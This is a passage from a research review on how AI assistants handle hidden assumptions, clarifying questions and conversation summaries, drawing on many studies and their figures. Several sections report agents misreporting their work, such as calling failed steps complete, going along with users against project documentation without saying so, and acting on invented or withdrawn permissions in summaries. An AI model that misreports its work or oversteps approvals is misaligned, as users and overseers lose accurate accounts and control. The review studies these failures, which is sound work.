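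*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether customer-service agents that think more also tell the user more. The agents served simulated users and had to write notes before every step in a tool whose contents the user couldn't see. Their replies didn't reliably get longer, and in several settings they got shorter. The requirement also lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of service. GPT-4.1's rate, for example, fell from 73.3% to 65.5% on shop tasks but rose from 44.0% to 52.0% on airline tasks.

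In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop's system could only cancel whole orders. Without the private notes, GPT-4o explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. With the notes, it asked only for the reason for the cancellation, and the customer agreed without knowing that the whole order would be cancelled.

The agent's note, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention the restriction either, so it doesn't show that the agent had the crucial fact in its notes and failed to pass it on. An experiment by Li and colleagues is also evidence against this explanation. They took 214 failed conversations, rewrote the agent's last message before its first change to the records, and let the conversation continue.

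| What the researchers added to the message | First action corrected | Whole task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words, no missing facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Content of the agent's own private notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Facts from a successful run without notes | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Content of notes from a successful run | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Showing the user the failed agent's private notes helped no more than showing padding. The notes apparently often lacked what the user needed to know, so showing a model's thinking doesn't replace identifying the facts relevant to the user's decision. The facts most often missing were corrections to the user's mistaken beliefs and limits on what the user could do. Even supplying the right facts turned few failed tasks into complete successes, because later steps could still fail.

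When private notes were required, a short instruction to tell the user about the current situation, limits, options and consequences before asking for a decision raised GPT-4o's overall success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. Compared with having no notes and no instruction, GPT-4o's rate was about the same and DeepSeek-V3.1's was slightly lower. A similar instruction for planning might be to state what a total leaves out before asking the user to approve it.

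### Whether the list matches what shaped the plan

A list of assumptions can be useful even if it isn't faithful, that is, even if it doesn't match what actually shaped the output. If one model audits another's budget and points out that it has nothing for travel, the user learns something true about the budget, but the auditor can't report why the first model left travel out. A model that audits its own work may seem to be reporting its actual reasons, but it may still be inferring plausible ones from the text. Wu's records include a reason for each choice, but the evaluation doesn't test whether those reasons are right.

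Wang and Zhang's example illustrates the difference. The agent's earlier reasoning shows that it moved away from the correct design to keep the error messages. The reasons they quote from its later report are that the requirement was ambiguous and the chosen design was the simplest, which seems to be at best a partial account. The report still identified the right choice to check, and when the agent checked it against the task, it fixed the code and passed all 69 tests.

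For planning, the reason usually matters less than whether the plan depends on the listed item. One could test this by changing the item and seeing whether the plan changes, but none of these studies does so in a way that establishes faithfulness. Wu changed listed assumptions but told the system to rewrite the code to match, so we can't tell from the result what had shaped the original code. Cheng and colleagues ran steering experiments on assumptions about what the user wants to hear. They found some link between the assumption and the reply, but hardly any between the assumption and whether the model accepted false premises.

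There is more evidence on whether models act in line with what they say. Su and Cardie (2026), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that models often flag an ambiguity when asked about it but answer directly when given the request. Another group found that agents that name a risk often act anyway. An assumption list could have the same problem. For example, a model may write "I assume all staff are local" and then schedule lunch around the remote staff's train.

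Reports by coding agents give an idea of how far users can trust a model's account of its own work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examines agents that keep extending their own code over many steps. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. The agents often tested their work, but they based the tests on their own reading of the task, so the tests didn't catch misreadings. In successful runs of the same steps, the main difference was that the agents checked their work against something independent. This is a good reason to have a different model audit a plan, or to check it against the user's own words.

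Such failures also occur in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error from a missing database column. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which an agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. That method misses false claims that nobody challenged, which are the most similar to unstated assumptions.

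Deliberate concealment seems to be less common than honest error, at least in simple tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tests 14 combinations of models and coding software, comparing their actions with what they told the user. In 12 runs, most never took a tempting shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst did so twice. They differed much more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code and three of the models never did. Whether a user hears about a doubtful assumption may therefore depend heavily on the product, although six replies per product is a very small sample.

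### Lists in long planning conversations

No study appears to have tested assumption lists in long planning conversations with real users. Each of Wu's tasks involves one request and one short program, and Wu leaves open whether the records improve developers' decisions. Wang and Zhang interrupt each agent once and score its code. Yang and Wang recruited no participants, and the service tests used simulated customers.

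Listing assumptions probably has an added benefit in multi-turn planning, because the list stays in the transcript, where the model's guesses are otherwise unmarked. If the list included "assumed: no travel costs", the model could compare that line with a later remark about remote staff. Whether models make that comparison 20 turns later is unknown.

The list is also one more thing for the user to approve. Because people skim, a reply of "sounds good" to a dozen assumptions is hardly better evidence of agreement than the same reply to the budget. Asking for only the few assumptions that would change the plan most might help, but the model would have to judge what matters to the user, and AssumptionMiner's severity ratings are themselves a model's guesses.

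Lists of assumptions also go out of date. With nine remote staff, the assistant could correctly list the missing fares as minor. If a tenth person then moves away, the budget reaches its limit, but the fares are still listed as minor and the user has no particular reason to reread the list.

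## Clarifying questions: whether models ask, and what asking does to people

A user can skim an assumption list and approve it without thinking, but a clarifying question calls for an answer. If the assistant in the workshop example had asked whether the 20,000 had to cover travel, the user would probably have mentioned the remote staff. Clarifying questions help only if the assistant asks them, picks ones that matter and uses the replies. The user also has to keep checking the plan afterwards, but a recent experiment suggests that answering questions makes people check less.

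### Whether models ask at the right time

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested how well ten models choose between asking and answering. They collected 1,020 unclear requests, such as "Help me write a report", and simulated six kinds of user for each. One kind answers the model's first question precisely, and another refuses. The other four give vague, off-topic, contradictory or false replies. In this test, the model should ask a question first, answer the request after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after any other reply.

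Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early and get worse as the conversation goes on. Most models' scores do fall steeply. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 71.8% at the first turn, 46.1% at the second and 41.4% at the third.

However, a model apparently gets credit at the second turn only if it also chose correctly at the first. The researchers separately report each model's average accuracy across the six kinds of user. For nine of the ten models, multiplying that average by the first-turn score gives a result within 0.3 points of the second-turn score. The table shows the figures for five of the models, in percent.

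| Model | First choice | Second choice on its own | Published second-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 56.3 |
| o3 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7 | 72.1 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 71.2 | 38.0 |

If this reading is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose about as well the second time as the first, and two of the models chose better. The decline with depth would then come mostly from compounding errors, and much less from models becoming less likely to ask as a conversation gets longer.

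The scores for each kind of user also give reason to doubt that models generally answer too early. Averaged over the ten models, 23% of first choices were premature answers. At the second turn, models answered too early after 22% of the unclear replies, but they also asked again after 34% of the precise replies and 56% of the refusals to say more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after 85.5% of refusals. Since four of the six kinds of user give unclear replies, answering too early and asking again needlessly were about equally common overall.

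The models may have asked more questions in this test than they would in ordinary use, because it makes them choose between asking and answering at every turn. Models almost never asked in the earlier test, which was built from real opening messages and didn't prompt them to consider a question.

Luo and colleagues also built a system that tracks which details are still missing and predicts the user's type. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4%. But the system picks from the same six user types that the researchers used to write the conversations, so it would probably help less with real people.

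### Questions before building software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with newer models. It adapts 100 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had cost a client at least $4,000. A coding agent gets the client's incomplete request and can question a simulated client, who knows all the requirements but answers only what the agent asks. When the agent decides it has asked enough, it builds the software without further contact. The task counts as solved only if the program passes every test.

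GPT-6 Astra solved 67 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 60. These scores are too close to rank the models with confidence. The researchers also varied what the agent could find out for two cheaper models. The table shows how many tasks each solved.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6 | 5 |
| Questions before coding | 49 | 39 |
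| Questions before and during coding | 26 | 13 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Asking helped a great deal, but it recovered only about half to three fifths of what the agents lost by starting from an incomplete request. They could ask unlimited questions but stopped early. Excluding unusually short and long conversations, they learned the full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. When they learned a requirement in full, they later described it wrongly only 3% to 6% of the time. Their main weakness in clarification was therefore thinking of what to ask, and the ask-or-assume rule fails at the same step. An agent like this might ask sensible questions about the workshop's venue and menu but stop before asking about travel.

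These results say little about whether agents ask without encouragement, because the instructions explicitly told them to clarify important details.

Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could also ask during coding. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent which learns new requirements halfway through confuses them with the assumptions already in its code. That fits the evidence that a model's earlier replies can mislead it. But the agents also understood the requirements less well at the end, so they may have asked less at the start because they could ask later. The researchers made this comparison only with the two cheaper models, and stronger ones may cope better.

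A planner can't rely on settling everything at the start. In the real conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The rest came up later, perhaps because nobody had asked or because the client hadn't yet thought of them.

### Noticing a gap and asking something useful

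In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) describe a good questioner as one that finds the missing details without wearing the user out. They had GPT-4o make three unclear versions of each of 750 complete programming problems, by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A script then answered the agents' questions. The table shows the share of missing details that some of the 11 agents recovered, and the average turn at which they recovered them.

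| Agent | Details recovered | Average turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 |

The second column of figures is misleading by itself because it counts only the details an agent recovered. CodeLlama-70B looks quick because it found the easy details and missed the rest. The researchers also combine the two measures into one score, giving full credit for a detail recovered at the first turn, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. GPT5-Coder scores 0.72, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.61.

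GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one question and followed up with another only after the user replied. Most users would probably prefer three questions in one message to three separate messages, although a long list of questions invites careless answers.

Vague words caused more trouble than missing details. When GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions, it solved 6.7% of the problems that contained a vague term and about 10% of those that lacked a goal or a condition. When the problems were clarified, it solved 89%. "Clean up the list" reads like a complete instruction, so its ambiguity is harder to notice than a missing sorting order. "Under 20,000" also looks precise but leaves unclear what the number covers.

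Li, Wu and Chang also report that some agents asked good questions in a single reply but poor ones over a conversation. Aider, running GPT-5, covered 83% of the key points in one reply and only 38% over several turns. All 11 agents scored lower over several turns, which is odd because the multi-turn score counts the questions from every turn. The two settings probably aren't comparable, so this isn't good evidence that asking well in one reply and asking well over a conversation are separate skills.

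*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that being uncertain and asking about it are separate skills. In its game, a speaker describes one of three grids of coloured squares and a listener has to pick it out. With only three options, it's clear when a description doesn't identify a single grid. Three models played the listener. The researchers first estimated each model's confidence by having it answer five times and measuring how often the answers agreed. They then ran the game again and told the models to ask if they were uncertain.

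Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right grid only about half the time but almost never asked a clarifying question. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds, but no more often for hard grids than for easy ones. GPT-5-mini was better at asking when it was likely to be wrong. It asked in 13% of rounds, and without the option to ask, it had been right in only 71% of those rounds, compared with 91% overall.

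Asking didn't help the larger Qwen model, even when a person answered. Ali and colleagues judged only 42% of its 116 questions relevant to the task. In one round the description was "Middle square is dark purple", and the model asked which grid the speaker meant, which was the puzzle it had to solve. One of the researchers answered all 116 questions, rewording the description when a question wasn't useful. The model's accuracy on those rounds fell from 77.6% to 74.1%, a difference of four rounds that could be chance, while its confidence rose slightly.

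A model can therefore fail by not being uncertain when it should be, by answering despite its uncertainty, by asking a question too general to help, or by not using the reply. Adding "ask if anything is unclear" to a prompt mainly addresses the tendency to answer despite uncertainty. The models in this study are small or fairly old, and nobody tested whether answers would have helped GPT-5-mini, so these failures may be rarer in current assistants.

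### Training a model to ask

Developers commonly train models on ratings of single replies, which make a clarifying question look worse than an answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead has a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each reply. It then scores the reply on the result's task success, brevity and level of engagement, the last of which is judged by another model. A question that leads to a better document three turns later can therefore score higher than a quick draft.

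They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the best-known version of the trained model scored 16.5% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13.0% on programming, compared with 11.0%. The reported average gain of 18.5% is relative, so it sounds larger than these differences in percentage points. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

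A later method measures more directly whether the questions recovered what the user had left out. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions before it writes a description for an image generator. The training works as follows:

1. A language model splits a very detailed description of a photograph into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check, such as whether the car is red.
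2. The researchers hide between one and 15 of these details, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant sees only the request. It puts one question at a time to a simulated user, who knows the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about.
4. The assistant gets as many questions as there are hidden details, then writes its final description.
5. A judge counts how many hidden details the description contains. If it contains seven out of ten, the reward is 0.7.
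6. The assistant makes 32 attempts at the same request. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The last step matters because some details are easy to guess. If a request mentions a beach, most attempts will include sand whether or not the assistant asks about it. That raises the group's average, so no attempt gains from including sand. An attempt does better than the others mainly by asking a question that uncovers a detail they missed.

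With a patient simulated user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. The improvement therefore came from the questions rather than from better guessing.

The training was much less successful at teaching the model when to stop asking questions. When the assistant could decide when to stop, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details, the trained versions usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The researchers also trained a version with impatient users who stopped answering at an unpredictable point, hoping it would learn to ask its most valuable question first. This version showed no clear advantage, even with impatient users.

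The gains carried over to people but were smaller. Seventy-six participants each tried to reproduce six pictures, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. The assistant asked a question at every turn, and the participant decided when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues measured how much closer each conversation brought the description to the picture's full description, and the gain was about twice as large with the trained model. People using the trained model also answered fewer questions, 2.8 on average compared with 4.9, and finished each picture in 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, so the conversations contained more words in total.

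These participants could look at the picture at any time, so they always had a right answer to give. Someone planning a workshop, however, may not have decided whether the company will pay the fares. A question can still help by making them decide, but this kind of training doesn't reward that.

The reward also requires a complete specification, which is rare outside the laboratory. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid needing one by giving the same request to several models and measuring how much their answers disagree. If the answers fall into groups with different meanings, the request probably needs a clarifying question, and the best question is the one whose answer brings the models closest to agreement. They then train a single model on examples built this way. Measuring disagreement can't reveal an assumption that all the models share, such as leaving fares out of the workshop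 budget. Yang and colleagues partly guard against this by having another model read the request itself and judge whether anything important is missing.

### What answering questions does to people

Most of this research assumes that a better-informed assistant leaves the user better off. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the user. Each of the 180 participants made three decisions from a set of six, which included renting a flat, planning a trip to New York and buying a smart lock. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

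Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement. Each participant saw three recommendations, of which one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. For example, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves and respected their answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every error by comparing the recommendation with the requirements on the same screen.

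| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, ones with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Described the error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

The effects on acceptance (0.38 standard deviations) and reading time (0.54) were both moderate. The drop in the last row could be due to chance. People who had answered questions also felt better understood (5.4 compared with 4.9 on a seven-point scale), were more satisfied (5.3 compared with 4.9) and saw less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

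The extra mistakes occurred almost entirely near the points the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the recommendations when the error was in one of those parts and 43% when it was in the part the assistant had not asked about. The second figure is close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions. People also described the error less often when it was near a question, 23% of the time compared with 37%.

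This fits the theory of grounding quite well. Someone who has answered a question and sees the answer reflected in the plan has good evidence that the assistant understood it, and may treat that whole part of the plan as settled. But the questions also made those parts match the person's preferences, and people may have read them less critically because they liked them. Zheng and colleagues think both played a role, but their study design can't separate the two effects.

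Suppose the assistant in the workshop example asks whether the budget should include fares, and the user says yes. The user is then less likely to notice if the new travel line covers 12 people instead of 15.

The experiment doesn't show that asking does more harm than good, because the researchers fixed the errors in advance and the questions had no chance to prevent any. If people accept 52% of faulty recommendations after questions and 39% without them, asking reduces the number of accepted errors only if it makes faulty recommendations more than a quarter rarer. In the freelance software projects, letting GPT-5.6 Luna ask questions cut its failures by 46%, from 94 to 51 out of 100. But the answers to those questions supplied missing requirements. The faulty recommendations in this experiment broke requirements that the user had already stated, and questions about preferences would do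 little to prevent such errors.

The participants also had only a small bonus at stake, and people spending their own money would presumably read more carefully. Even so, the results suggest that satisfaction and speed are poor measures of how good a question is. The people who used CollabLLM were more satisfied and finished sooner, but we would expect the same if they had checked less.

### Reviewing a plan before it runs

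Another way to keep users involved is to show them the whole plan before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers examined what happened when people could intervene at either stage.

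People repaired some faulty plans and some errors in execution, which improved the results. But in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. Most importantly, it didn't teach them when to trust the agent. He and colleagues think this is probably because a plan can be wrong and still look plausible. The workshop budget is an example, since every line in it is reasonable.

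Pointing out the assumptions may not solve this. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when they read the usual long record of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which helped people find errors faster and feel more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This is discouraging for assumption lists, although the agent's tasks were to look up answers to questions. A user who knows their own workshop may be more likely to notice a wrong assumption.

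Users may also see an error and let it go. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants overlooked the step where an agent first went wrong because it kept working and they expected it to correct itself. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 people using commercial agents, describes a participant who got travel advice suited only to someone flying or going abroad for the first time, an assumption the participant thought was wrong. By contrast, many users of an agent that operated a computer didn't notice errors at all.

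### Ask, assume or act

OpenAI and Anthropic give their models fairly similar guidance on when to ask clarifying questions. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble of asking. They should usually attempt the task, state their assumptions and ask where that helps, unless a mistake would have serious consequences or the request is especially unclear. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is truly ambiguous. Waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out alone, so Anthropic wants it to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are clear and easy to reverse.

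Some products pause before acting. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent reads the project and proposes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it. Users can then object before any code depends on the plan, but they are also in the same position as the people in the experiments who reviewed plausible plans.

The ask-or-assume rule implies that asking first is best when a mistake would be a much bigger problem than the question, the user knows the answer, and the assistant can't find it out. But many questions are unnecessary, such as the 45 one design agent asked about complete briefs, and every question risks making the user less watchful.

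Users can avoid some clarifying questions by saying more at the start. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short requests with requests rewritten from a checklist covering the model's role, the context and the format of the answer. In four tasks, including planning a holiday in Europe, answers to the rewritten requests scored 7.5 out of 8, compared with 6.7 when the model asked questions first and 5.7 for the short requests. But this is weak evidence, because the people who ran the models also scored the answers. The checklist was also too general to have reminded anyone about fares.

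Stating an assumption and going ahead is better than asking when the assumption is probably right and the user can easily correct it. It's also the obvious choice when the user has declined to answer, the situation in which the models in ClarifyMT-Bench most often kept asking. The main drawback, as with assumption lists, is that the user may not read the assumption.

Acting first and revising later suits choices that people find easier to judge than to describe. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, many people wanted to pick their own flights because their criteria, such as the number of stops, the time of day and their frequent flyer miles, depended on one another in ways that were hard to put into instructions. Such a user would learn more from seeing three real flights than from answering ten questions. Acting first works only while revising is easy. Some participants in *When Should Users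 Check?* preferred to download a slightly wrong file and fix it themselves, but a user can't do the same with a venue after paying the deposit.

An assistant planning the workshop could use all three. It could ask about fares, write "assumes a cold lunch" beside the catering line, and show a few venues without asking what style the user prefers. Zheng and colleagues add that the assistant should do extra checking on the parts it has asked about, because the user is least likely to check those. Once the user says that fares are included, the assistant should recount the travellers before it presents the new total.

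## Restating the task and training models to follow it

If a model guesses wrong about what the user meant and no clarifying question reveals the mistake, the guess stays in the transcript and later answers build on it. Some remedies remove the model's earlier guesses from what it reads, usually by restating the user's requirements in one place. Others train the model to give those guesses less weight.

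How much this can help depends on the task. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which Qwen2.5-7B had received a task in pieces, deleted the model's earlier replies and had it answer the last message again. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 54% on calls to software functions and from 60% to 78% on arithmetic, but by only about 5 points on database queries and programming. In the experiment that replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged", function calls also improved most, but programming got worse.

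### Repeating what the user said

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested two simple ways to restate the task. In the recap condition, the user reveals the task in pieces as usual, then sends a final message that lists all the pieces. In the snowball condition, every message repeats the earlier pieces before adding a new one. The table gives average scores over four tasks.

| How the task arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
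|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Reminders every turn (snowball) | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Final recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Full request | 93.0 | 86.8 |

The recap recovered about half of what the models had lost, although some of this gain may come from the extra attempt it gave them. The researchers call the recap unrealistic because an assistant can't know which message will be the last. But a user who is about to pay for a venue does know this and can write the recap then.

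GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it saw the list of pieces on its own and 76.6 when the same list followed a conversation. The conversation itself must have lowered the score, even with every requirement restated at the end. This supports the researchers' advice that users ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. But the assistant writes this summary from a transcript that includes its own guesses. In the workshop example, it might list "budget of 17,000" as a requirement, so the user should check each line before copying it.

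### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues automated the restatement by putting a second model, which they call the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. Their system works as follows:

1. The researchers collect pairs of examples. Each pair has a conversation in which a model failed a task given in pieces, and the complete request with which it solved the same task. They used five tasks of each kind and left these out of the test.
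2. A model called the Refiner compares the two halves of each pair and writes a few general rules for getting from the conversation to the request. One rule is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies.
3. The Mediator reads the rules and the current conversation, then writes one complete request in the first person, as if the user had written it.
4. The assistant answers that request without seeing the conversation.

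| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, task in pieces | 53.6 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| Average score, after rewriting | 73.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Gain, all four tasks | 20.3 | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| Gain, function calls | 40.2 | 40.6 | 45.7 |
| Gain, average of the other three | 13.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |

The gain in function calls is so large that the test format probably explains part of it, since a single complete request gives the assistant no reason to leave out calls it has already made. The other gains are still substantial.

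It's less clear how well the rules would carry over to people, because the Refiner learned them from the same simulated user that appears in the test. Liu and colleagues expect real users to supply similar pairs when they rephrase a request until it works. One of their example rules is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it, which is roughly the opposite of Lewis's rule that silence lets an assumption stand. Their rule seems sensible for an assistant, but it wouldn't have helped with the workshop, where the user wrote "sounds good".

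A plain summary of the conversation did much worse than rewriting. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7 and lowered its score on database queries from 52.5 to 44.9. Mem0, a memory store that saves facts from a conversation and looks them up later, reached 56.5.

The summary probably did poorly because it preserves the assistant's guesses along with everything else. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* provides some evidence for this. When a model condensed each conversation faithfully, the assistant's accuracy on database queries was 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another, compared with 56.1% when it used the original transcript. When the condensing model was not told to look for mistakes, it did not point out an error by the assistant in any of 340 summaries.

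### How a guess becomes a recorded fact

A summary of the workshop conversation might read "Approved budget: 17,000. Reserve: 3,000." Both figures are accurate, but the summary leaves out that the assistant chose the 17,000 and that the reserve exists only because nobody costed the fares. A model that continues from the summary alone also lacks the transcript's record of who wrote each message.

Many products write such notes automatically. When a session nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary, usually written by the same model. This is called compaction, and the user may never read the summary.

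In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for invented permissions and restrictions in these summaries, using small open models and made-up office and coding tasks. Each task came with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. In new tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained a permission that the record contradicted. For restrictions, the figures were 1.2% and 2.4%. These are probably underestimates, because the two AI readers that confirmed the cases saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

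In one case, someone approved a change and later withdrew the approval. The summary still listed the approval as valid, and an agent working from it made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent never made the change. Over 120 runs, this kind of edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7, but Chu chose that comparison after seeing the data. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 over 48 runs. Most of the false permissions in the first set of tasks either extended approval to delete one record to other records or presented a pending request as approved. An assistant makes much the same mistake when it takes "sounds good" as consent to leave out travel.

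Summaries also lose things the user did say, which reopens choices the user had settled. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summarizer was asked to include constraints. Later summaries can't restore a dropped rule because they have no source for it.

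They also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 19% of the users' instructions were missing from the next summary. The share was 6% for instructions about what to build, 36% for how to work and 37% for what to leave alone. In planning, "ask me before you book anything" would therefore be more likely to be lost than "find a venue for 40". The loss barely affected the newer models' scores on the programming tasks, probably because the agents could reread their own files, but a plan that exists only in a chat has no files to reread.

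Compaction can also discard the model's good decisions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, restarted one coding session many times from a point where the agent had chosen a solution but hadn't built it. Without compaction, the agent followed through in all 15 runs. After a standard summary, it did so in 13 of 35, and most of the runs that changed course wrongly concluded that the solution was impossible. The researchers' own method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, raised this to 24 of 35. The experiment covered only one session, and the summariser didn't have access to the private reasoning in which the agent had stated its decision. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about deleting everything a model has written.

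### Resetting the transcript

*Agentic Context Management* tries to discard the assistant's mistakes without losing its useful work. Before the assistant replies, an analyser does the following:

1. It reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants.
2. It compares the assistant's earlier work with that specification and notes what fits and what doesn't.
3. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the specification, the work that fits and the user's latest message.

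The system's default is based on the reset described above, but it can also keep the conversation and append the analysis, or have a model rewrite the whole conversation. On the full set of 107 database questions, resetting raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, while deleting the assistant's replies raised it to 69.2%. On 100 programming tasks, resetting raised accuracy from 83% to 92%.

Keeping the assistant's replies out of step 1 seems to matter a lot. The researchers tested this on tasks selected for difficulty, using the version that appends its analysis. In arithmetic, the assistant's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% when the analyser was given the replies while writing the specification, compared with 60% with no analysis. Telling the analyser to rely only on the user's requirements didn't close the gap. This is a single run on 20 problems, but it suggests that a model checking a conversation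 can pick up the assistant's mistaken assumptions. It also suggests that Liu and colleagues' Mediator, which reads the whole transcript, might do even better if it were given only the user's messages.

Resetting is much less useful when the assistant's messages contain something the next step needs. In simulated telephone support calls, the assistant's side of the transcript held the results of its checks on the customer's phone. Deleting that side reduced success to zero for all three models in the main comparison. With resetting, the models still succeeded on some calls, but success was 7 to 12 points lower than with the full transcript. The system is also poor at picking out individual mistakes. In a sample of 66 passages written by assistants, it kept only five and discarded every passage that had been helping.

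Many conversations don't need such an intervention. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a model to read 150 real ChatGPT conversations and found that earlier replies had misled the assistant in about 14% of turns. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes that users correct or delete earlier turns themselves. This avoids relying on an analyser, but users can correct only what they notice.

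### Finding the turn that went wrong

In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) try to find the particular misunderstanding. In their example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. Every flight it then proposes is wrong, but the user's rejection doesn't show which of several recorded requirements is incorrect.

Their system, Loci, checks which recorded requirements would have ruled out each flight the user might want. A requirement's score is the total probability of the flights it excludes. Suppose three equally likely flights remain after the rejection, and two conflict only with the recorded time while one conflicts only with the recorded price limit. The time then has a two in three chance of being the mistake, and the price limit one in three. Flights that conflict with several requirements count for less because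 they would require several misunderstandings. Loci drops a requirement with a high score, asks the user about one with a moderate score, and otherwise carries on.

Morosini and colleagues tested this in games of Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both sides. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed another 8.1 turns on average to find the answer, compared with 20.2 for the best simpler method. Starting over took 41.8, but it discarded everything the user had said, unlike moving a list of requirements to a new chat. In a more realistic test, the researchers inserted errors into hotel searches and similar requests. Loci needed 2.6 turns and starting over needed 3.2.

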